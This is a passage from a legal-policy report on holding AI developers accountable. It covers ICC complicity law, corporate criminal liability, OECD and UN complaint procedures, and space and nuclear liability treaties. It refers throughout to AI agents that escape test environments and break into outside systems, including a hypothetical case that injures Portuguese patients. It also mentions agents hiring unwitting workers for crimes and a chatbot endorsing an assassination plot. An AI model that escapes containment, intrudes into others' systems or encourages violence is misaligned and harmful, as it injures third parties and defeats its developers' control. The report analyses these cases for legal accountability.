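Article 25 of the *Rome Statute*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires an accomplice to help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Some lawyers read this strictly to mean that the accomplice must want the crime to happen, so a salesman who cares only about his commission is innocent. Others think he need only mean to help with what he knows the customer is doing. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only knowledge, and under English law, someone who intends to assist a crime is guilty even if he is indifferent to whether it happens. Wilmshurst and colleagues call the ICC's test "rather high" and expect many heads of technology companies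 to escape liability, but not the head of a domestic provider that an authoritarian leader has built up to carry out his regime's criminal policies.

The prosecutor may be able to avoid this dispute. According to the text in CJAD's *Common purpose*, the same article covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, if that person knows the group intends to commit the crime. An army unit or a secret police force is usually such a group. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the executive knew the group intended to commit particular crimes, and a customer's reputation for brutality is weaker evidence of that.

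### The prosecutor's policy and the American sanctions

The ICC prosecutor's office has shown interest in such cases. On 3 December 2025 it issued a policy on crimes that people commit or assist by digital means, which ASIL described as the first major response of its kind by an international prosecutor. The office said it was prepared to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators", as quoted in GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*. The policy does not enlarge the court's jurisdiction. The office's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, published in March 2025, states that ordinary hacking is outside the office's remit and that the office would apply the usual rules on the guilty mind when autonomous AI tools have unforeseen effects.

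Under the final policy, the office may write to a company or its officers to put them "on notice" that they seem to be involved in a crime, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025). An executive who received such a letter and kept supplying the customer could hardly deny knowing what the system was for.

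A prosecutor who sent that letter to California would risk being personally sanctioned by the United States. President Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025, and by December the United States had imposed them on eight judges and three prosecutors over investigations of American and Israeli officials. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). Human Rights Watch and three other organisations had sued over the sanctions a week earlier. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the latest measures as part of a campaign to "dismantle" the threat he says the court poses to national sovereignty (Law Society of Ireland's *ICC’s ‘deep concern’ at fresh US sanctions* (2026)).

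The sanctions affect officials' daily lives. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost his bank accounts, and Microsoft cancelled his court email address, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president denied that the company had stopped serving the court. The court depends heavily on American technology companies, so an investigation of someone at a frontier AI developer could rely on software from that developer or one of its investors.

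### Business defendants since 1946

National and military courts have tried business people for helping to commit atrocities, or for paying those who did.

| Case | Accusation | Duration | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B (British military court, Hamburg) | Supplying poison gas used to murder concentration-camp prisoners | Eight-day trial in March 1946 | Death sentences for the supplier's owner and his deputy; a technician acquitted |
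| IG Farben (American tribunal, Nuremberg) | Planning aggressive war, plunder and slave labour | Eleven-month trial ending in July 1948 | 13 of 23 managers convicted; longest sentence eight years |
| Lafarge (France) | Financing terrorism in Syria | Nearly ten years from complaint to verdict | Company and eight people convicted in April 2026; appeals pending |
| Lundin (Sweden) | Complicity in war crimes in Sudan | Investigation began in 2010; trial from 2023 to 2026 | Judgment due on 17 February 2027 |
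| Amesys (France) | Complicity in torture in Libya | Complaint filed in 2011 | Judicial investigation; apparently no trial yet |

In the first two trials, liability for supplying Zyklon B depended on whether the defendants knew it was being used to kill people. Bruno Tesch's firm legitimately sold the gas as a pesticide, but former employees testified to a report showing he knew of its use on people. The prosecution did not have to show that he wanted anyone to die. IG Farben owned a large share of the company that controlled the gas, but the Nuremberg judges acquitted its directors over the gas because the evidence did not prove that they knew about the murders. The judges convicted five of the directors over slave labour, including at the company's factory next to Auschwitz.

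Lafarge, a cement maker, paid armed groups including Islamic State nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014 to keep its plant in northern Syria running. A Paris court fined the company €1.13 million, the maximum for the offence, plus €4.57 million for violating sanctions, according to Global Cement's *Lafarge to appeal conviction for financing terrorist groups in Syria* (2026). Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison, and the judge ordered him to start serving the sentence immediately (ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Jihadists in Syria* (2026)). Given Lafarge's size, the prison sentences were a much heavier punishment than the fines. The company had already paid American authorities $778 million when it pleaded guilty to a related charge in 2022.

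A separate French investigation concerns Lafarge's alleged complicity in crimes against humanity. In 2021 France's highest criminal court held that an accomplice to such crimes must know about them but need not share the perpetrators' aims. An AI executive who sold to a regime committing these crimes might therefore be easier to convict in France than in The Hague.

In the Swedish case, prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former heads of Lundin Oil, of asking Sudan's government to make its army responsible for security at an exploration field. They say the two men knew this would mean seizing the area by force (ThePrint), and that soldiers and allied militias then bombed and burned villages. Both men deny the charges. The prosecutor wants ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter (Arab News, *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*, 2026),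 and the forfeiture of 2.38 billion kronor (over $200 million) from the company. The trial was Sweden's longest. The defence asked for up to 800 million kronor in costs (Andersen, *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet*, 2026). The court had planned to give judgment in December 2026 but postponed it because it had not finished writing it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026).

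Amesys is the closest of these companies to an AI developer. It sold Muammar Gaddafi's government a system for monitoring internet traffic. Libyans joined the case, saying the regime tortured them after reading their messages. In 2021 investigating judges placed the company and several executives under formal investigation, a stage that comes before any trial. Amesys denies complicity. A developer that sold a model for reading intercepted messages could expect a similar complaint, but it might have replaced the model many times before a court heard the evidence.

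All these defendants chose a customer or partner, or exploited forced labour. None of the trials concerned an accident, so they are of little help to the Portuguese patients.

### How a company acquires a guilty mind

Ordinary criminal law is broader than the Rome Statute and often applies to companies. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which a company can have only through its people. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) compares the two main approaches. In the United States, a company is guilty if any employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. England traditionally held a company guilty only if someone at the top committed the crime, but it recently widened the test to include crimes by senior managers acting within their authority.

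An autonomous agent breaks both chains of liability. American hacking law, for example, punishes someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. The agent that entered the Portuguese records firm was neither an employee nor a manager, and the law does not recognise it as having a mind. None of the developer's employees meant to attack a real target. A prosecutor could therefore prove every physical element of the crime and still have nobody to charge. It might be different if an engineer had strongly suspected that agents were attacking real companies and deliberately avoided looking at the logs, because American courts often treat such wilful blindness as knowledge.

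The gap is even wider if the agent recruits people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes agents that hire workers through online platforms for small tasks, without the workers knowing that the tasks serve a crime. It also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen. When Chail told his AI companion about the plan, it replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not focus on the liability of Replika, the company behind the chatbot.

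Slabe concluded that no existing offence squarely fits what the agents did to Hugging Face. That is probably right for a break-in that injures nobody, but crimes of negligence punish the carelessness of the people in charge, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the agents had a guilty mind. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained power line started a wildfire. If one of the Portuguese patients had died, a Californian prosecutor could have tried the same approach, relying on the earlier escape. However, PG&E's fine was only about $3.5 million, and no executive went to prison.

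The patients in the example survived, and California has no general crime of injuring someone through carelessness. Portugal has one, so a prosecutor there could investigate the employees who resumed the tests. Bringing them to Lisbon would be difficult, because the United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is a serious crime in both countries.

### Proposals to close the gap

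The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system somewhat like an employee. If a company controls the system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Prosecutors could then charge companies with existing crimes. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove and that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt.

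Slabe prefers a new offence modelled on a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. For AI, the prosecutor would have to prove that the company developed and deployed a system that caused harm above a set threshold. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

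This offence would fit the Portuguese example well. The prosecutor could prove the injuries and trace the agent to the developer, and the developer would have to explain why it patched one hole and resumed testing without making sure there were no others. To do so, it would have to produce its own records, which would partly solve the problem of access to evidence. But the threshold could exclude near misses like the Hugging Face case, and a court would have to decide what precautions are reasonable in an industry with few settled standards.

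Krook goes further and proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Slabe accepts strict liability for missed reporting deadlines but not for serious crimes. If a court could convict a developer that had taken every sensible precaution, a conviction would be weak evidence that the developer had done wrong.

### Charges and investigations so far

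No prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier developer or any of its executives over something an AI system did, though two investigations have come close. In February 2026, French authorities searched X's Paris offices and summoned Elon Musk for an interview in a case that partly concerns sexual images and Holocaust denial generated by Grok. In April, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the Florida State University gunman. Both investigations concern chatbots' responses to users rather than agents that escaped from tests.

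Crashes involving self-driving cars have led to criminal charges. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its backup driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In October 2023, a self-driving Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal safety regulator. In 2024, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid trial.

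### The case against criminal liability

One objection is that prosecutors may charge whoever was closest to the machine, as they did in the Uber case. At an AI laboratory this could be the engineer who configured the test, even if executives had set the deadline and refused to pay for better isolation. Charging the company avoids this problem, but shareholders then pay the fine and the executives may lose nothing. Since the 1940s, American courts have allowed senior managers to be convicted of certain food and drug violations that they had the power to prevent, even if they did not know about them. Extending that rule to AI would put pressure on the executives who make these decisions, though such convictions usually carry light penalties because they require so little fault.

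A more serious objection is that criminal liability could discourage companies from looking for and reporting incidents, even more than disclosure laws and civil claims may already do. Insurance and company funds can pay damages, but employees would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. If prison were a realistic possibility, employees would want their own lawyers before speaking to outside investigators such as METR, and managers might prefer not to commission a search like Anthropic's.

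Lawmakers can reduce this effect without giving up prosecution. NASA's confidential reporting program for pilots excludes accidents and crimes, and pilots still use it to report lesser mistakes. The US Justice Department often declines to prosecute companies that promptly confess, cooperate and fix the problem. That policy protects the company more than its staff, so an AI statute might also need to bar prosecutors from using an employee's prompt safety report against her. Under Slabe's proposal, a developer could cite its monitoring and disclosures as evidence of reasonable precautions, which would give it a reason to keep good logs.

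Legislatures could also start with concealment, as prosecutors did with Cruise, by making it a crime to knowingly hide an escaped agent from the authorities. A court would not have to decide what an AI system intended or how safe a laboratory should be. The developer in the Portuguese example told the records firm about the intrusion as soon as it found it, so the crime would have applied only if the law had also required developers to report the first escape.

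## Complaints to OECD contact points and UN experts

Two international procedures allow scrutiny of a company's conduct without a prosecutor or a lawsuit, though the company may ignore both. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has guidelines for multinational companies. Governments that follow them run offices called national contact points, which hear complaints. The UN appoints human-rights experts, who write to companies directly.

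### What the UN Guiding Principles expect of a developer

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles restate the duty of states to protect people from abuses by companies. Under them, companies should respect human rights even where national law requires less, and victims should have access to a remedy.

What a company should do depends on how it is connected with the harm.

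| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own agent breaks into a hospital's systems during a test | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | It keeps adapting a model for a police force that uses it to find dissidents | Stop contributing, press the customer to change, and share in the remedy |
| Its business links it to the harm | A contractor mistreats the workers who label its data | Use its influence over the contractor |

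A company should also carry out human-rights due diligence, which means assessing the harm it might do, acting on the results, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it publicly. If it can't deal with every risk at once, it should begin with the most severe, including any harm that would become irreversible with delay.

An AI developer would start this work before training by asking whose data it uses, who labels the data, and whom the model could hurt during tests. It should consult people and organizations outside the company that might suffer, such as hospitals, as well as its customers. Before release, it would repeat the assessment with the finished model and be prepared to hold the model back. In the Portuguese example, the developer would have had to find out why its first agent escaped, and whether others could, before it resumed testing.

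The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies a similar process to AI. It is voluntary, but it covers companies that test and evaluate models as well as those that sell them, so a developer could not rely on anything like the research exemption in the EU's AI Act. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that follows OECD complaints, criticises the guidance for not listing the harms AI can do. A complainant must therefore argue that an escaped agent is a risk the company should have assessed, which is not difficult after the incidents of 2026.

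### How a complaint proceeds

Fifty-two countries have contact points. Any interested person or organisation, from any country, can complain to one about a company that operates in or from that contact point's country, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Complaints can't be anonymous, but complainants can ask the contact point to keep their identities confidential, as Accountability Console's *OECD NCP* explains.

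The contact point first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If so, it offers to mediate. It then publishes a final statement, which may contain recommendations and, in some countries, a finding on whether the company followed the guidelines. Later it is supposed to check what the company did.

A case against Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, went through most of these stages. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, Telenor decided to sell its business there, which had 18 million subscribers. SOMO, a Dutch research group, complained in July 2021 on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar. SOMO said Telenor had not properly considered how the sale might harm customers whose data the army could obtain. The contact point checked the list of organisations but kept their names confidential for their safety.

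The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) describes what followed the complaint. The contact point accepted it after two months. Telenor asked to postpone mediation until its staff were safe, and the two sides met in Stockholm in June 2022. They agreed that Telenor would pay for an independent study of the digital risks to people in Myanmar and that both sides would explore a fund to help those in danger. The study took until April 2024, and the talks then collapsed, apparently over the fund.

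In December 2025 the contact point found that Telenor's due diligence had been inadequate for the risks. Telenor had systematically put its employees' safety ahead of other people's, and it had not planned for a responsible exit when it entered the country. The contact point recommended that Telenor help to design and finance the fund, but it had no power to order compensation. It had declined Telenor's request to wait for the outcome of a related court case.

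The procedure took more than four years, but it produced a public study and a reasoned finding without requiring the complainants to prove that any particular customer had been hurt.

### How often complaints produce a remedy

Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record, and closed 56. The OECD's figures for the closed cases are below.

| Result in 2025 | Cases |
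|---|---|
| Rejected at the first assessment | 26 |
| Agreement between the parties | 7 |
| No agreement, and a finding that the company broke the guidelines | 7 |
| No agreement and no finding | 16 |

One closed complaint in eight ended in an agreement. The share that gave victims a remedy could be lower, because a company can agree to rewrite a policy without paying anyone. When the parties failed to agree, it was most often because the company had refused mediation. The average case took 29 months, against a target of 12 to 14.

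OECD Watch reviewed 250 complaints from the complaint system's first 15 years and concluded that they had almost never led to companies being held accountable, according to SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*. OECD Watch's *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2018) found that 13 of 18 complaints completed in 2017 brought victims no remedy, and OECD Watch (2019) counted only two NGO cases with a remedy in 2018. For 2024, OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* reported three agreements through contact points and one outside the process. These counts cover complaints by communities and civil-society groups, so they can't be compared directly with the OECD's counts.

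Follow-up is weak too. Contact points had planned to check on 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported on only six. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations, two had carried out none, and the contact points drew no conclusion in the other two cases.

The patients in the Portuguese example should probably ask an established group to file for them. Among cases closed in 2025, contact points accepted 86% of complaints by NGOs but only 39% of those by individuals. Part of the gap must come from the quality of the complaints, since many individuals don't know what a contact point can handle.

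### Technology companies before contact points

In the best-known technology case, Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point in February 2013 about Gamma International, which sold FinFisher, spyware that secretly takes over phones and computers. They said Bahrain had used it against activists. Mediation failed, and in 2015 the contact point found that Gamma had no adequate human-rights policy or due diligence. It could not establish whether the company had supplied Bahrain, because Gamma would not discuss its customers. A year later, the contact point reported no progress on its recommendations. Contact points cannot compel companies to hand over evidence, as American courts can through discovery, so an AI developer could leave the same gap in the evidence by withholding its agent logs.

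A case about Uber is closer to AI. In April 2021, the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers complained to the Dutch contact point about drivers' pay and how Uber blocked drivers from its app. According to the OECD, the contact point found in May 2025 that Uber had broken the guidelines in three ways. One was that drivers could not properly understand or challenge a decision to block them, which mattered more because algorithms were involved and some drivers alleged racial bias. Uber is American, but it runs its international business from Amsterdam. The same approach might work in Ireland, where several frontier developers have their European headquarters.

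Other findings have been milder. Canada's National Contact Point ended a case about the security-technology company Genetec in 2025 by recommending that it publish a single human-rights policy and explain its due diligence better.

Nobody appears to have filed an OECD complaint about a frontier AI model. In the nearest case, young Rohingya refugees complained in 2021 about Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar and asked Meta to pay for education in their camps. Amnesty International reported in 2022 that the US contact point was considering the case. More technology complaints are likely. Thirteen of the complaints filed in 2025 concerned the information and communication sector, nearly double the sector's usual share, and the OECD expects its AI guidance to affect how contact points handle such cases.

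### Whether the American contact point works

The American contact point would matter most for frontier developers. Fifteen cases closed in 2025 involved a company based in one member country and harm in another, and the contact point in the company's home country led 10 of them. If the patients complained in Lisbon, the Portuguese contact point would probably have to hand the case to the American one and assist.

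The U.S. National Contact Point, part of the State Department in Washington, is still operating. It had between two and three full-time staff in 2025, fewer than Portugal's office, although it received 16% of all complaints from 2023 to 2025, more than any other country's office. There is less evidence that it finishes cases. Its *Final Statement* (2024), on a complaint by three Congolese men against the American company Strategos Group, appears to be one of the latest final statements it has issued. The US government had promised a new advisory body, a policy against reprisals and other improvements, according to Global NAPs' *USA*.

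By long-standing practice, the American office does not decide whether a company has broken the guidelines, so even with enough staff it would offer complainants less than the Norwegian office does. A developer that refused mediation there would face only a public statement with recommendations.

### Letters from UN experts

The UN's special rapporteurs are unpaid, independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to follow a subject or a country. Anyone can send them information. A rapporteur who finds the information credible can write to the company and its government to set out the allegations and ask questions. The UN normally publishes the letter and any reply after 60 days. The complainant does not have to go to court first, which makes this the quickest procedure available to the patients.

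The replies are often disappointing. In 2019 David Kaye, then the rapporteur on freedom of expression, asked the Israeli spyware company NSO Group how its new human-rights policy would work in practice. NSO defended its checks on customers but said confidentiality prevented it from discussing them. In 2025 Francesca Albanese, the rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, named more than 45 companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, in a report on businesses that she said supported Israel's occupation. She had written to the companies beforehand, and 15 replied.

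In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Albanese. Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited her "threatening letters" to American companies as one reason. Her case was unusual because she had also urged the International Criminal Court to investigate executives. Still, another expert might now hesitate to write to a developer in California, and the developer has less reason to worry about a letter if its own government will take its side.

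### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, and neither can hear a complaint. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who summarise research for governments. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and they don't cover military AI. The panel can describe escaped agents as a general danger, but it can't demand a company's logs or find that the company did wrong.

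The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups, is next due in 2027. A government could criticise a developer there, but the meeting could not order the developer to attend or answer.

Venturini and Meira, who took part in the first meeting, welcomed its attention to the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. They want the UN to strengthen its existing human-rights procedures and make AI a permanent part of their work. However, most of those procedures examine states. In one of them, governments regularly review each other's human-rights records. This process depends heavily on cooperation, and the United States did not attend its own review in November 2025.

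### What a non-binding finding is worth

Victims announced their lawsuit against Telenor in October 2025, two months before the contact point issued its finding. The timing does not support the law blog Eye on ESG's use of the case as an example of a finding leading to a lawsuit, a risk lawyers often raise with companies. The victims filed the lawsuit in Norway on 8 April 2026 and are seeking €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor's subsidiary gave to the army, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit re sharing customers data with Myanmars military government*. Telenor says it had no real choice (Hallam, 2026, *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data*).

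The complaint was mainly about the sale, but the lawsuit is about what Telenor did before it left Myanmar, and it relies on evidence from whistleblowers, according to DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet. The finding may give the judges some background on what Telenor should have known. It could be more useful to Norway's parliament, which was moving towards an inquiry into the government's role as Telenor's majority owner, according to SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale*.

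Courts seem to have used the standards more than the findings from complaints. The Dutch judges in the Shell case drew on the UN Guiding Principles to interpret Shell's duty of care, although no contact point had ruled on the matter.

Findings have had clearer effects on banks and investors. In 2018 the Australian contact point criticised the bank ANZ over a loan to a Cambodian sugar company accused of driving families off their land. ANZ agreed in 2020 to give the families its gross profit from the loan. In 2022 the British contact point found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had readmitted a Thai company without properly checking similar allegations against it. The parties resumed talks three years later, after the contact point wrote to follow up, and reached an agreement. The Church of England sold its shares in the mining company Vedanta in 2010, five months after the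 British contact point criticised the company, although the Church acted on advice from its own ethics advisers.

Governments can penalize companies that refuse to take part in a complaint. In 2015 Canada said it would withhold diplomatic help abroad from China Gold International Resources, which had refused to take part in a complaint about a mine in Tibet. But only 17% of contact points told the OECD that they inform the officials who decide on export credits and similar support. American AI developers depend on their government for contracts, chip export rules and help against foreign regulators, so a similar US policy would give them a strong reason to cooperate, if the government were willing to adopt one.

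A finding would help the Portuguese patients most if it came from the contact point in Dublin or Lisbon and criticised the decision to resume testing. Pension funds, and hospitals that buy the developer's products, could act on it without waiting for a court. But it would not replace a lawsuit, and at the usual pace it would arrive after California's two-year deadline for injury claims, so the patients would have to sue before they knew the outcome.

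## Proposals for a new tribunal or liability treaty

An OECD contact point can hear the Portuguese patients' complaint but can't order anyone to pay them. The ICJ can order payment, but only Portugal could bring the case, and only against another state. Governments could close this gap with a new liability treaty, like those they have already written for satellites and nuclear reactors.

### What existing courts lack

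A purpose-built institution would need power over companies, a way for victims to apply, access to technical evidence, authority to issue urgent orders, and money to pay awards. No international body has all five, but governments have provided each one in some other field.

| Need | Where governments have met it |
|---|---|
| Power over companies | A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can hear disputes involving seabed mining companies |
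| Access for victims | People in 92 poorer countries could claim directly from a fund if a Covid vaccine supplied through the Covax programme injured them |
| Technical evidence | Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can enter private chemical plants |
| Urgent orders | In 1999 the Law of the Sea tribunal restricted Japan's experimental tuna fishing four weeks after Australia and New Zealand asked it to |
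| Money | A UN commission paid about $52 billion to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, out of Iraqi oil revenue |

The tuna case is an encouraging precedent for challenging dangerous AI tests in court. The judges could not resolve a scientific disagreement about the fish stock, but they ordered the parties to act with "prudence and caution". A year later, arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction over the case and cancelled the order.

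Funding would be harder to arrange. Iraq paid because the Security Council took a share of its oil revenue after it lost a war, which nobody could do to the United States. The vaccine fund, which did not require claimants to prove fault, is a more realistic model. But Tran warns that a publicly financed fund for AI could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies kept the profits. Financing the fund through a levy on developers would avoid that.

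### The Space Liability Convention

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes states pay for damage caused by satellites and rockets. Under the text in JAXA's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), a launching state is "absolutely liable" (a form of strict liability) for damage on the ground. A state is a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch or provides the territory or facility. If several states qualify, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them.

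Only states can claim compensation, and they do so through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. They do not have to go through the other country's courts first. If the two governments have not settled after another year, either can demand a claims commission of three members. A state can't block the commission by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair then decides alone. But the award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound.

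The leading case began on 24 January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet Union had given no warning. Canadian officials asked about the reactor that day but received only partial answers, in March and May. Searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, some of it radioactive enough to kill. JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) reproduces Canada's statement of claim and the final agreement, which give these sums:

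| | Spent (C$) | Claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| First search, January to April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| Second search, April to October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |
| Paid by the Soviet Union in 1981 | | 3,000,000.00 |

Canada received about half of what it claimed and a little over a fifth of what it spent. The claim already excluded interest and anything Canada would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, according to *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982). The governments negotiated in three sessions during 1980, and the settlement contained no express admission of legal liability. "This is the best deal we could get," a Canadian spokesman told UPI (1981). Canada never asked for a claims commission, whose award the Soviet Union could have ignored.

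The convention covers only death, injury and damage to property. Nobody was hurt, so Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. A state whose companies had lost data or income because of an AI agent would need a similarly generous reading of "damage to property", or a treaty with a broader definition of damage.

For AI, the equivalent of the launching state could be the country where a developer trains a model or runs an agent. Victims would no longer have to prove that the government had failed to supervise the company, which would be hard to prove at the ICJ. The government would also have a financial reason to supervise the company. American law already requires private launch companies to have a licence and to insure against claims by outsiders for up to $500 million.

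The United States and China might not accept the same rule for AI, even though both belong to the convention. In 1972 governments carried out almost all launches, and each launch was visible. Responsibility was also easier to prove. One piece of Cosmos 954 had Cyrillic letters on it, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs. An AI agent can work through other people's servers and leave nothing that identifies its developer. An AI treaty would have to require companies to keep logs, and perhaps let a tribunal presume responsibility if a company withheld them.

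### The nuclear liability conventions

The nuclear conventions put strict liability on the company that operates the reactor, though victims must still prove that the accident caused their loss. According to WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a factsheet from a nuclear transport industry body, the operator is the only party liable, so victims cannot sue its suppliers. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. As a rule, only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and other member countries must enforce their judgments.

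Most countries cap the operator's liability. The conventions set a minimum for the cap, and some add public money.

| Convention | Minimum cap | Public money on top |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (1960, as revised) | €700 million | Raises the total to €1.5 billion for countries that also joined the Brussels Convention |
| Vienna (1963) | $5 million at its 1963 gold value | None |
| Revised Vienna (1997) | 300 million SDR | None |
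| Supplementary Compensation (1997) | 300 million SDR | A common fund to which members contribute |

The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and 300 million SDR was worth about €372 million in late 2021. Countries may set higher limits, and Germany, Japan and Switzerland have no limit. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, countries with nuclear power provide more than 90% of the money in the common fund, and half of it is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. An AI treaty could create a similar fund and charge countries according to the computing power their companies use.

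Losses can be far larger than these amounts. Japan required the operator of the Fukushima reactors to have ¥120 billion of cover for the site. After the 2011 disaster, the operator paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, with the government's financial support. Japan belonged to none of the conventions at the time, and the Soviet Union belonged to none when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, so neither disaster tested whether the conventions work.

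*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for frontier developers, who would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses, and would have to buy insurance. Trout argues that competition tends to reward the developers that most underestimate the danger, and that compulsory premiums would counteract this. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks, and could then inspect laboratories and demand precautions without losing customers to a cheaper rival. American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect reactors. When one company ignored warnings from the nuclear industry's own safety institute, the institute shared them with the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives.

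The cap is the weakest part of this proposal. Trout wants it well above what a developer could pay, but also suggests that a limit much higher than about $200 billion would not make developers more careful. In the earlier example of a $20 trillion disaster, the developer had assets of $500 billion, so a $200 billion cap would cut its expected liability from $50 million a year to $20 million. That cap is still more than 600 times the AI insurance cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025.

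It is also harder to identify the operator of an AI system than that of a reactor, which stays in one place under one licence holder. A chatbot may involve a developer, a cloud company and a customer that adapts the model, and Tran notes that the customer may be a small firm that could not pay. This is less of a problem for an escaped test agent, because the developer normally runs it. But exclusive liability would then protect a testing contractor such as Irregular, even if its mistake had caused the escape. Germany and Austria raised a similar objection when governments were drafting the Paris Convention.

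Insurers also know much more about how reactors fail than about how frontier AI might. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but notes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

### The International Criminal Court as a guide

The space and nuclear treaties provide for compensation after an accident, but a treaty banning dangerous AI development would need a way to punish companies that broke the ban. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests learning from the International Criminal Court, because arms-control bodies mainly monitor governments, whereas private companies would do most of the banned work.

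Pearce would borrow complementarity, the rule that leaves cases to willing and able national authorities, so an international body would not have to supervise every laboratory. Pearce would also borrow the duty to cooperate, because a company might have its headquarters in one country, its engineers in another and its data centre in a third, and investigators would need help from all three. Pearce also wants to stop a company from developing a model unlawfully in a lax country and then profiting from it elsewhere.

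The comparison has weaknesses, many of which Pearce acknowledges. The court tries individuals for atrocities, while an AI body would mostly deal with companies that had exceeded a technical limit. He thinks governments are unlikely to let an international criminal court judge AI development, and prefers penalties like those in the EU's AI Act. Member states can also ignore their duty to cooperate, as Mongolia did in 2024 when it welcomed Vladimir Putin despite the court's warrant for his arrest. A government that hosted a valuable data centre might be just as unwilling to act.

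The court hasn't solved the problem of how to pay victims either. In 2024 its judges ordered about €52 million in reparations for victims of Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander. He had no money, so the court's trust fund had to look for donations.

### Current proposals for AI treaties

Most proposed AI treaties are designed to prevent a disaster and contain little about compensation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The suggested thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, all lower than the 10^26 in California's SB 53. Some would allow only an international laboratory to build models above a second threshold, and some would ban development above a third.

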